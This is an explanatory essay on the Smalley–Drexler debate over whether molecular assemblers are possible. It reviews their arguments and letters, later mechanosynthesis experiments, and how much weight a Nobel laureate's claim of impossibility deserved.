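# The Smalley–Drexler debate: when should a leading scientist's claim of impossibility count?

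## What Smalley and Drexler argued about

Between 2001 and 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley and the engineer Eric Drexler argued in print about whether anyone could ever build a molecular assembler, a device that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Drexler had proposed such devices in the 1980s and introduced the word "nanotechnology" to describe what they would do. Smalley held that chemistry makes them impossible. They never agreed, and people outside chemistry still cite the exchange when asking how far to trust an eminent scientist who calls a technology impossible.

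Smalley was a professor of chemistry, physics and astronomy at Rice University. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-like molecules of carbon, and then studied their tubular relatives, carbon nanotubes, until his death in October 2005. Drexler was a research affiliate at MIT when his first book came out in 1986. He earned a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology there in 1991 and cofounded the Foresight Institute, which tries to prepare society for advanced technologies. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the last letters between them. In one, Smalley thanked Drexler for the book that had started him in nanotechnology.

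### Chemistry by machine

A chemist who wants a new molecule usually mixes ingredients in a liquid, where they tumble about until they collide and react. The chemist chooses the ingredients and the temperature but cannot steer any single molecule. Drexler illustrates the difficulty in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a later edition of the 1986 book, with a large, lumpy molecule that has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. If the chemist wants to replace only the hydrogen atom "five up and three across" from a certain bump, stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because small molecules seldom react only at one particular site among so many similar ones.

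Mechanosynthesis would get round this by using a machine to hold the large molecule still and press a small reactive one against a chosen spot until an ordinary chemical bond forms. An assembler would repeat the operation under program control, building a solid object a few atoms at a time.

Living cells already contain something similar to an assembler. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies, producing a protein. Drexler took ribosomes as proof that programmable molecular machines can exist. But a ribosome works only with amino acids and adds them only to the end of a chain, whereas an assembler would use many kinds of small molecule, attach them anywhere on the workpiece, and make things no cell makes, such as diamond fibre.

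*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey by two of Drexler's allies, describes an arm he designed with about 4 million atoms, measuring 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) by 30. He made it stubby because heat keeps every part of such a machine vibrating, and a thin, floppy arm would drift onto the wrong site. Drexler calculated that an arm this stiff could direct a molecular fragment to the correct end of a carbon–carbon double bond with perhaps one error in 10¹⁵ attempts.

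### Two books, two kinds of machine

In his popular book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers, and that the technology would arrive within ten to fifty years. He answered doubts that anything so small could work reliably by pointing to the cell, where some machinery copies DNA with less than one error in 10¹¹ operations because enzymes proofread the result.

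He also warned that if someone built a replicating assembler that could move about and feed on living matter, its descendants might consume the living world, a scenario known as grey goo. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

*Nanosystems*, which Drexler based on his doctoral thesis and published in 1992, is a technical treatise with chapters on thermal vibration, placement errors, energy loss and mechanosynthesis. An appendix explains his method, which he called theoretical applied science or exploratory engineering. It uses known physical law to study what devices are possible before anyone can build them. The book's main proposal is a factory-like system in which sorting devices select and orient small molecules from a solution, belts and rollers press them together into blocks, and arms join the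 blocks into larger ones. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, ten stages of progressively larger and slower machines would produce an object of about a kilogram in about an hour.

This scheme still allowed replication, since a factory able to make all its own parts could produce a second factory, also in about an hour, though no single arm or belt inside it could copy itself. The two books overlap somewhat, as *Nanosystems* also contains a design for a minimal assembler. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later reviewed the subject, treated the mobile assemblers of 1986 and the factories of 1992 as separate proposals, and noted that Drexler considered his analysis of the assemblers more uncertain. He came to call the goal of building the factories molecular manufacturing, and later atomically precise manufacturing.

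### Smalley's article and its arithmetic

Smalley had doubts about Drexler's ideas before their public debate. A mailing-list post by Forrest Bishop (1997) quotes him as granting that Drexler's robotic picture would almost certainly work at scales above one nanometre. He thought the problem lay within the cubic nanometre around the reaction site.

Smalley took that thought much further in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which Scientific American published in September 2001 with a subtitle saying that such robots would "never" arrive. He argued that when two molecules react, the bonds around the site shift together, and each atom's behaviour depends on its neighbours. To control the reaction fully, a machine would have to control all of those atoms at once, each with its own manipulator. Bueno's *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* reproduces the two objections Smalley drew from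 this. The manipulators are also made of atoms, so they are too big to fit around the reaction (fat fingers). An atom will also bond to the manipulator holding it, and often will not come off where it should (sticky fingers).

The same article contains a calculation that explains why Smalley wrote about "nanobots", meaning assemblers that copy themselves, when he could have written about assemblers in general. He began with one machine that places a billion atoms a second and asked how long it would take to make a mole of product, which is about 6 × 10²³ atoms and, in his example, weighs 30 grams:

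6 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10⁹ atoms per second = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years.

A lone assembler is therefore useless for manufacturing. Smalley then supposed that the machine itself consists of a billion atoms, so that it can build a copy of itself in one second. The copy does the same, and the population doubles every second. After sixty doublings there are 2⁶⁰ machines, about 10¹⁸. Between them they place 10²⁷ atoms a second:

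6 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10²⁷ atoms per second = 6 × 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds.

That comes to 50 kilograms of product every second. By this calculation, an assembler matters economically only if it can replicate, but people also feared that kind of growth, from one machine to a billion billion in a minute. The machines in Smalley's example would together weigh about 50 kilograms after the first minute. With enough materials and no overheating, a second minute of doubling would bring them to some 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, far more than the mass of all life on Earth. Both the economic promise and the grey goo scenario depended on exponential replication, and Smalley rejected both: "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world."

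Drexler and seven colleagues replied the same year in *A Debate About Assemblers*, published by the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. They wrote that many reactions need only two partners, one fixed to a surface and the other on the tip of a single tool, so there would be no crowd of fingers around the reaction. They accepted that stickiness would affect some reactions but denied that it would affect all of them. They added that ribosomes build proteins without running into either problem, which would be surprising if both problems were fundamental.

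They also objected to Smalley's assumed rate of a billion atoms a second. *Nanosystems* assumes about a million operations a second, and they said the machines would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds at Smalley's speed. The slower rate makes his times a thousand times longer. The sixty doublings would take about seventeen hours, and a lone assembler would need 19 billion years, so the work would still require enormous numbers of machines.

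### The letters of 2003

On 16 April 2003, Drexler sent Smalley an open letter accusing him of attacking a straw man. He also sent it to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed guiding chemical synthesis by positioning reactive molecules mechanically, without "Smalley fingers" that grip individual atoms. He called for an independent scientific review and closed with Smalley's own remark that scientists who say something is impossible are probably wrong.

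Smalley promised an answer within weeks. After more than two months without one, Drexler (2003) wrote again. His letter, *Toward closure*, lists statements in which Smalley had seemed to endorse building one atom at a time, then to reject it, then to endorse it again. Drexler also states his own claim more exactly, saying that the aim is to control where each atom ends up in the finished product, as ordinary chemical synthesis does. He says this does not require a machine to grab all the neighbouring atoms separately while they react.

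The reply came in Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, on 1 December 2003. The magazine reprinted Drexler's April letter, followed by three new ones. Baum gives the full text of all four.

Smalley opened by apologising for any offence and welcomed what he took to be agreement that fingers cannot place atoms one by one. He argued that positioning a reactive molecule would take even more fingers, because it contains several atoms. He agreed that Drexler's assembler could do precise chemistry if it worked like an enzyme or a ribosome, as the April letter suggested, but he asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would replace damaged ones. Enzymes also need water, so a machine that depends on them cannot make anything unstable in water. Smalley listed silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium among the things biology cannot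 produce. If the assembler worked without water, he said, it would rely on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler replied that the factory contains "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", only computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes. He argued that because machinery brings the reactants together, most unwanted encounters never happen. The machinery needs no fingers to hold the atoms within each reactant, since they stay bonded to their neighbours. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer changes the reactants or their positions, or picks a different target. He expected such steps to run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer, and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the analysis. To develop such a factory, he suggested starting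 with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution and using each generation to build a more controllable one.

Smalley's last letter is the angriest of the four. He accused Drexler of abandoning their discussion of "real chemistry". Pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, he wrote, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. His argument concerned degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which the atoms in a reaction can move. Each atom has three, so a reaction among ten atoms has thirty. An arm that holds a molecule rigidly sets six of them, three for the molecule's position and three for its orientation. Smalley argued that the reactants have to follow a particular path through all those dimensions, and that an arm controlling only a few would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought the list of reactions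 that would work reliably this way was "very, very short", and that a longer list would require an enzyme-like tool at the end of the arm and a liquid for it to work in.

Drexler published no further reply in the magazine, but in June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on the issue raised by the 2001 arithmetic. They argued that large-scale production requires vast numbers of tiny machines, but that these can be simple arms fixed inside a factory. An Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), compares an arm removed from the factory to a light bulb removed from its socket. The factory itself could no more move about than a desktop printer can, and it would need purified raw materials. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the runaway scenario "an obsolete distraction",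 but maintained that physical law does not forbid it. He was more worried about what people would choose to make with such factories, and he regretted not having described the factories sooner.

### Money and fear

By then other writers had taken up the image of the swarm. In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long essay in Wired, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and enjoyed it, but conversations with physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book, found its chapters on danger more alarming than he remembered, and warned that grey goo could start with "a simple laboratory accident". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* brought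 the theme to a wider public in 2002.

The United States government was meanwhile spending heavily on nanotechnology research, coordinated by the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Most of this research had nothing to do with assemblers. Smalley was one of the initiative's leading advocates. In a contribution to a federal report, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and urged that fear of them should not stop the initiative. Drexler, by contrast, argued that the technology's potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would end in a backlash against the scientists who made them.

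Nanotechnology kept its federal funding. On 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The White House's *President Bush Signs Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) reports that federal nanotechnology funding had grown by 83 per cent since 2001. AIP's *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that the act authorised a further $3.68 billion over four years, though Congress still had to appropriate it. The act, which the National Academies reprint, also ordered a feasibility study, but of "molecular self-assembly", a term that ordinarily means molecules joining without a machine to place them. Mark Modzelewski, who spoke for the nanotechnology industry, told a reporter that Congress had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", in remarks collected by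 Nanotechnology Now.

In his final letter, Smalley turns from chemistry to this public alarm. A few weeks earlier he had spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had been asked beforehand to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". He read the thirty best. Nearly half of the students who wrote them assumed that such machines could exist, and most feared for their own future once the machines began to spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in telling children that no such monster would ever exist.

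## Whether Smalley refuted Drexler's actual proposal

Smalley could have misdescribed Drexler's machine and still have been right that nobody can build it. Whether he attacked a straw man is therefore a separate question from whether the chemistry would work.

### The machine Smalley described

Smalley was making both finger objections years before his 2001 Scientific American article. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he described the dream he was criticising as "a little robot that picks up atoms and sticks them in particular patterns". The 2001 article described a robot with more fingers, one for each of the five to fifteen atoms that Smalley thought take part in an ordinary reaction, all within a space no more than a nanometre across.

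Drexler's texts describe a different machine from the one Smalley criticized. Freitas and Merkle quote his first paper on the subject, from 1981, which proposes "mechanical arms wielding molecular tools" to strain existing bonds while forcing new groups of atoms into place. The assembler he described in 1986 also holds reactive molecules. Most of the reactions in *Nanosystems* use a single tool with a reactive group at its tip.

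Baum illustrates one of Drexler's reactions, which leaves a carbon atom on a workpiece. The tool ends in a highly reactive carbon atom, joined to the rest of the tool by a double bond. The arm pushes this atom into a strained double bond on the workpiece, and it bonds there. The arm then twists 90 degrees to break one half of the double bond to the tool, and pulls to break the other. The twist is meant to keep the atom from sticking to the tool, and no fingers hold the neighbouring atoms. This was a design on paper, but it shows that Drexler had considered how to release an atom and had not proposed the many fingers that Smalley ruled out.

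The 2003 letters suggest why Smalley got this wrong. He asked whether the nanobot had a living cell inside it to produce enzymes, and what liquid it would use. Some later readers infer that he had never opened *Nanosystems*, whose designs use conveyors and arms instead. That is plausible but unproven, since his last letter refers to "all of your writings" as if he knew them.

In his defence, Smalley told Drexler that he was answering *Engines of Creation*. In that book Drexler promised that assemblers could build almost anything that natural law allows, and he used the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading. Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase appears nowhere else in the book, and that Drexler also wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Even so, a reader who remembered the promise and the heading could easily picture a robot that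 puts any atom anywhere.

Drexler's letters added to the confusion. In April he wrote that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no Smalley fingers, and in his next letter that his factories contain no enzymes. The statements are consistent, because in April he only compared assemblers to enzymes. But Smalley had read the comparison as a description of the tool on the end of the arm and based most of his reply on it, so he took the later statement as a retreat.

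Smalley later repaired his argument by extending it from single atoms to whole molecules. Bueno explains that this makes the original difficulty worse, because it now arises for every atom in the molecule. The strawman charge is justified against the 2001 article, but it does not answer the later version, which addresses something Drexler did propose.

### Sixty degrees of freedom

The repaired argument depends on a count that Smalley had already given Pescovitz in 1997. He said that a reaction critically involves 10 or 20 atoms near the site, which makes 30 to 60 degrees of freedom, and that a machine has to control every one. A rigid arm sets only six, which leaves 24 uncontrolled with 10 atoms and 54 with 20. If a precise reaction required control of them all, no arm could carry one out.

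The physicist Richard Jones thinks the machines in *Nanosystems* will be far harder to build than their supporters expect, but he rejected Smalley's argument in a post on his blog Soft Machines, *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (MNT is molecular nanotechnology, Drexler's programme). He asked what guides the atoms when a chemist heats ingredients in a flask. The chemist controls none of the sixty degrees of freedom, yet many reactions give a good yield of the intended product.

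His explanation uses the idea of an energy landscape. Each place in the landscape stands for one arrangement of all the atoms, and the height of the ground is the energy of that arrangement. The starting molecules lie at the bottom of one valley and the products at the bottom of another, with a mountain pass between them. Side valleys lead to unwanted products. Heat jostles the atoms, so they could in principle cross any ridge, but their chance of reaching a given height falls exponentially as the height increases. At room temperature the thermal energy is about 0.0257 electronvolts (a unit suited to the energies of single bonds). A pass that is 0.3 electronvolts higher than its neighbour, less than a tenth of the energy of a typical carbon–carbon bond, is therefore harder to cross by a factor of

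e^(0.3 ÷ 0.0257) ≈ 120,000.

Almost all the molecules cross the energy landscape at its lowest pass. The shape of the landscape guides the atoms, so the reaction doesn't need the fingers Smalley thought were necessary. If his argument were sound, it would also rule out ordinary chemistry. Jones adds that mechanosynthesis should make the reaction easier to control, because fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other leaves the atoms fewer ways to move.

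This refutes the claim that a machine must control every atom, but it does not show that every product a designer might want has a good reaction path. Jones agrees with Drexler that when the path is bad, the chemist should change the conditions or choose another target, but that leaves open how many useful targets have a good path.

Smalley had come close to accepting this in 1997. He told Pescovitz that the finger needed a catalyst or enzyme at its end, "and then I think you can do it." A catalyst opens an easier route between the same two valleys. Drexler's second letter in Baum likewise proposes placing other groups of atoms beside the reactive one, to reproduce the effects of catalysts and solvents. So by 2003 both men thought the arm needed a carefully designed cluster of atoms at its end, though Smalley thought the cluster would also need a liquid around it.

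### Chemistry without water

Bueno presents Smalley's argument about water as a dilemma. If the assembler's tools need water, that limits what it can make, and if they work without water, they rely on unknown chemistry. Bueno thinks Drexler addressed neither possibility.

Smalley based the dilemma on the statement that enzymes and ribosomes "can only work in water". This was already known to be false for enzymes. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov, a chemist at MIT, had found that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents that contain almost no water. A commenter on Jones's post at Soft Machines cited Klibanov's research against Smalley, adding that some enzymes work better in such solvents. But the finding helps Drexler only a little, because Klibanov's enzymes still sat in a liquid, were made by living cells, and did not build silicon or steel.

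Drexler gives a better reply in his letter, though only in passing, when he mentions chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react at a surface and leave a solid film. Manufacturers use it to make diamond and semiconductors, two kinds of material that Smalley's enzymes could not produce. Chemists therefore already knew a good deal about building such solids without water. Vapour deposition does not control where each molecule lands. Drexler proposed to add that control mechanically, and in 2003 he had supporting calculations but no working machine.

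### From "never" to a short list

In 2001 Smalley wrote that assemblers would "never" be built. In his last letter he allowed that a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably, but he still concluded that nobody could build an assembler. That conclusion now also depended on the list being too short to build one from, which is a claim about the range of mechanosynthesis that only experiments can test.

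Freitas and Merkle note in their survey that one feasible design would prove assemblers possible, whereas a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. This is a fair reply to the claim that assemblers can never be built, but it gives much less support to the promise that they could build almost anything, which depends on a large number of reactions working.

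The list had at least one candidate before Smalley's article came out. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues reported in Physical Review Letters that they had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to assemble a molecule of biphenyl, which consists of two linked rings of carbon atoms. The microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. It can map individual atoms and push them around. Hla's team removed the iodine from two molecules of iodobenzene, used the tip to bring the remaining rings together, and joined them.

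Jones suspects that Smalley's argument would have ruled this reaction out, but he adds two caveats. The team worked at 20 kelvin, or −253 °C, presumably so that the molecules would stay where the tip put them. Pushing the rings together was also not enough to join them, so the researchers had to change the rings' chemical state by passing electrons to and from the tip. A purely mechanical example followed in 2003, the year of the letters, when Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed a microscope tip gently into silicon to pull out a chosen atom, and also put an atom back into a gap.

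These experiments were still a long way from the diamond structures that Drexler's supporters wanted to build. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, complained at a public debate in 2005 that nobody had managed even the most basic step, mechanically removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. He then got funding to try it himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that his work on diamond went badly, while silicon looked more hopeful.

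Moriarty thinks Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and raised flawed objections to its chemistry, although he credits Smalley with other important criticisms. He also praises *Nanosystems* for choosing a kind of material suited to the method. But he sees no reason to assume the method extends to almost every element, and he does not believe it can be scaled up to make large objects from arbitrary materials.

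Jones's own doubts are about the machinery. In the discussion under another post at Soft Machines, he accepted *Nanosystems*' method for calculating thermal vibration, but objected that nobody had applied it to a mechanism of any complexity. An ordinary workshop can cut a one-inch part to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The same proportion in a part 10 nanometres long is a thousandth of a nanometre, less than a hundredth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond, and Jones expected heat to make such precision difficult at room temperature. A commenter replied that parts this small can flex without wearing out, so they can tolerate a looser or tighter fit. Jones answered that squeezing them together could increase friction and set off unwanted reactions, and he wanted simulations to settle the matter. The question would remain even if mechanosynthesis were reliable, because a factory also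 needs working bearings and gears.

### Mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026

The most direct tests of Smalley's chemistry come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. Users of a scanning tunnelling microscope seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of its tip are arranged, so the company reversed the roles of tip and surface. Its tools are single molecules standing on a flat silicon surface, and the moving probe above them ends in a clean, flat patch of silicon where the building takes place. Each tool is a tiny cage of atoms with three legs that bond to the surface and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine.

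Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used such a tool to remove single hydrogen atoms from the silicon. They applied a voltage to strip off the iodine and expose a reactive carbon atom, then lined up the carbon beneath the chosen hydrogen. Next they set the voltage to zero and closed the gap in steps of 0.05 nanometres. They calculated that the hydrogen has to cross a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts when the gap is wide, and that this barrier shrinks and finally disappears as the gap closes. At 4.4 kelvin, heat could not have carried the atom over, so the probe's motion had to remove the barrier. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials.

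In terms of Jones's energy landscape, the machine lowered the barrier until the atom could move to a lower-energy position. The researchers used one tool and no liquid. After aligning the tool, they moved the probe along a single line and let the energy landscape determine motion in the other degrees of freedom.

Sticky fingers were a bigger problem. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried to make the tool leave its pair of carbon atoms on bare silicon. After the pair bonds to the silicon, pulling the probe away strains several bonds, and the result depends on which breaks. The bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom and the new bond between carbon and silicon have nearly equal calculated strengths, at 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts respectively. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. Often it tore a silicon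 atom out of the surface instead.

The team then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of the bond within the tool to 5.488 electronvolts, and they shortened the legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 63 at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The researchers used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms across. Sometimes a stray silicon atom remained on the surface, and they could remove that too. Smalley was right that stickiness matters, but in this case chemists could choose a tool that used it.

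Getting a tool to release its carbon reliably required changing the silicon surface. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the silicon with hydrogen and used a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from each target. The silicon now held together firmly when the probe withdrew, and the original germanium tool left its carbon pair in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). The team repeated the operation with fresh tools to place nine pairs in the shape of an X.

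They also built upwards, bonding a second carbon pair to one already in place to make a chain of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four operations, which succeeded in 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of attempts. If the operations are independent, the sequence should work about 70 per cent of the time. A sequence of a hundred operations, each with a 93 per cent chance of success, would work less than once in a thousand tries, so building anything much larger requires better yields or a way to correct mistakes. In his calculation for the arm, Drexler allowed one error in 10¹⁵.

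These results refute the general form of both finger objections and show that some precise chemistry works on dry surfaces in a vacuum. They have not yet disproved Smalley's prediction that the list of workable reactions would be short. The company has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, place carbon pairs and join carbon to carbon, all on silicon and all with closely related tools. Carbon, silicon and germanium are in the same column of the periodic table, so the experiments barely test Moriarty's doubt about other elements. All the trials took place at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) or colder, while Drexler designed his arm for room temperature. The company hopes to commercialise the method and treats the underlying data as proprietary, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

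Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 overview of the company's papers, does not claim otherwise. In the experiments, a laboratory microscope cooled with liquid helium does the positioning. Chemists make its tools by ordinary synthesis, and each tool is spent once it has given up its carbon. No one has used mechanosynthesis to make a working machine part, let alone an arm that could make another arm. Drexler's design for such an arm contains about 4 million atoms, while the X, made of nine carbon pairs, contains 18.

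## How much Smalley's authority was worth as evidence

Few people who read the letters in December 2003 could check the chemistry themselves. They had to decide how far to trust a Nobel laureate who called assemblers impossible and an engineer who had spent two decades designing them. A careful reader could have concluded that nobody was about to build an assembler, but that Smalley's authority was not enough to show that nobody ever would.

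### What each man knew

Do the Math's *Futuristic Physicists?* argues for asking academics about futuristic technology, because they have the training to separate the possible from fantasy. With assemblers, it was hard to know which academics to ask, because the proposal combined chemistry, mechanics and the engineering of large systems, and hardly anyone had worked on all three.

Smalley knew a great deal about chemical reactions. In his reply in the magazine, Drexler said that some of Smalley's questions, such as how the machine would detect errors and replace damaged parts, belonged to systems engineering, where designers routinely add spare components and margins for noise. That is true, but a machine fails if any essential part fails, so a chemist who could show that mechanosynthesis never works would not need to know anything about conveyors. Drexler had to be right about all of the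 reactions, bearings, heat and error rates. He had thought about the whole system for longer than anyone, but as Bueno observes, he had produced only theoretical devices.

Smalley's expertise had a different limit. Chemists mostly study molecules that meet by random motion, and by 2003 only a handful of researchers had used a microscope to push two reactants together at a chosen spot. Smalley's claim that this would usually give the wrong product was therefore an educated guess.

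A reader with no chemistry could also see that Smalley's letters did not engage with Drexler's best work, since he asked about enzymes in a machine designed without them. The same reader could spot another weak step in Smalley's last letter, which Baum prints. Smalley wrote that because Drexler had failed to provide "a working strategy", Drexler must implicitly agree that the idea could not work, but Drexler had referred him to a technical book.

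Drexler did not fully answer the strongest version of Smalley's argument either. He named materials that chemists already make by other methods, but in the magazine he never listed reactions known to work when a machine positions the molecules. He said that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". The New Atlantis (2004) likewise reported that no one had sustained a scientific case against him. But most researchers had ignored the proposal, so the book could have gone unrefuted for ten years even if it was wrong.

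### What each man stood to gain

Smalley directed a new $33 million nanotechnology centre at Rice, according to MIT Technology Review. He also wanted public money for the whole field. AIP's *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999) reports that he told a House hearing that products might be ten or twenty years away, so a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company yet. If voters came to associate nanotechnology with grey goo, he and his colleagues could lose their funding, and declaring the dangerous machines impossible removed that problem.

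Smalley did not invent his objections to protect the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He described fat and sticky fingers to Pescovitz in 1997, before President Clinton proposed the initiative and before Bill Joy's essay made grey goo famous. But in 1997 he said only that abundance would "probably not" come through universal assemblers, and he thought an arm with a catalyst at its end could do the chemistry. By late 2000 he was calling assemblers an "impossible, childish fantasy", and in 2001 he said "never". His chemical argument had barely changed, but he had become more confident in it as he gained reasons to want it to be true. That does not prove bad faith, since people can become surer of an argument by thinking about it, but it gives an outsider reason to take his objections more seriously than his certainty.

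Drexler had as much to gain as Smalley, and perhaps more to lose. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes him travelling to Washington at his own expense in 1992 to promote molecular nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee. He later advised President Bush on the direction of national research in an open letter published by Edge. His ally Ralph Merkle testified beside Smalley at the 1999 hearing and also asked for federal money, comparing the project to building nuclear weapons or lunar rockets. Drexler's reputation depended on assemblers, whereas Smalley would still have had his Nobel Prize and his nanotubes if they turned out to work.

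Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters in the magazine, and Smalley did not address the suggestion in his reply. This is one difference in Drexler's favour, because asking for a review is risky for someone who expects to lose.

### Smalley's changes of position

MartinBaldan's *Why did Smalley change his mind?*, on a Foresight Institute page, quotes a 1996 talk in which Smalley looked forward to building "atom by atom" in the dry world, without water or living cells, and said he was confident of success. In May 1999 he told a Senate committee in writing that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". Lok (2013) quotes him telling the House a month later, while he was having chemotherapy, that "we are about to be able to build things" in this way. But in his 2001 article he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".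 In March 2003, presenting to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, he again described the ultimate nanotechnology as building one atom at a time.

Drexler read this sequence as Smalley taking up a position, abandoning it and taking it up again. But Smalley's view may have changed less than that. In a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute from his contribution to the federal report on nanotechnology's effects on society, he praised building "one atom at a time" and, a paragraph later, called nanobots impossible. He can hardly have changed his mind in between, so by "one atom at a time" he probably meant any chemistry that leaves every atom in a definite place, including the growth of a nanotube, and objected only to having a robot place the atoms.

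On that reading his beliefs were consistent but he worded them carelessly. This still mattered, because members of Congress heard the phrase from a man asking for money and could not know which kind of building he meant. The 1996 talk is also awkward for his later argument about water. In 2003 he asked whether Drexler really believed in enzyme-like chemistry "with only dry surfaces and a vacuum", but in the talk he had himself called for atomic perfection on the dry side.

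Drexler's wording also changed. In July 2003 he argued for "atom-by-atom control", meaning control over where each atom ends up. Elsewhere he has called the idea of literally building atom by atom a technically inaccurate popularisation. He told Smalley that his proposal "is, and always has been" to position reactive molecules. That is a fair description of the chemistry, but the machine he proposed had changed from a mobile assembler to a factory.

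### Whether other experts agreed

One expert's doubts are worth more when others reach the same conclusion through their own reasoning. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides wrote in the same issue of Scientific American as Smalley. *The Evolution of Nanomachinery*, a Slashdot summary by csy (2001), reports that he too doubted mechanical assemblers, because he thought biology and chemistry were better guides to nanomachines than mechanical engineering. Later sceptics had other reasons. Richard Jones worried about precision in the presence of heat, and Philip Moriarty about the range of elements. Objections at the Nottingham debate, transcribed in *NanoDebate*, included the friction and random jostling that dominate motion at this scale.

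These doubts made it more likely that assemblers would be very hard to build, but did not show that building them was impossible. They also did not support Smalley's own argument, which Jones and Moriarty both thought was mistaken.

Drexler had fewer independent supporters. The seven people who signed the 2001 reply with him included Merkle, Robert Freitas and Christine Peterson, his co-founder at the Foresight Institute. When a reporter for Washington Monthly (2000) asked Peterson about random thermal motion, she said she was ashamed that people still raised it, because "it has been dealt with in the literature", much of which Drexler had written himself.

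Official approval of Smalley's view was not independent evidence for it either. Nanobot's *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a commentary written as the letters appeared, argues that government and business adopted his view because it was convenient, without carefully studying the science.

### "Probably wrong"

Drexler ended his April letter with a remark Smalley had made to Washington Monthly in October 2000, that scientists who call a thing possible tend to expect it too soon, but those who call it impossible are "probably wrong". The magazine used the remark to support optimism about nanotechnology in general. A footnote in the version of the letter Drexler posted online shows that Chemical & Engineering News quoted Smalley that same month dismissing nanobots as a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream". Smalley evidently did not apply the rule to himself. Drexler also had reason to be wary of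 it, since its first half casts doubt on forecasts like his own of ten to fifty years.

The remark resembles the first of Arthur C. Clarke's three laws, which the science-fiction writer set out in his book of predictions, *Profiles of the Future*. Murphy and Doherty discuss the book in *Think Small*. Clarke wrote that an "elderly but distinguished scientist" is almost certainly right to call something possible and "very probably wrong" to call it impossible. Futility Closet's *Rules of Thumb* (2012) prints the law beside a reply from Isaac Asimov, who wrote that when the lay public rallies with great fervour to an idea that such scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Neither writer had counted cases to support his rule. Clarke's rule favoured Drexler, but Asimov's favoured Smalley because assemblers had a devoted lay following.

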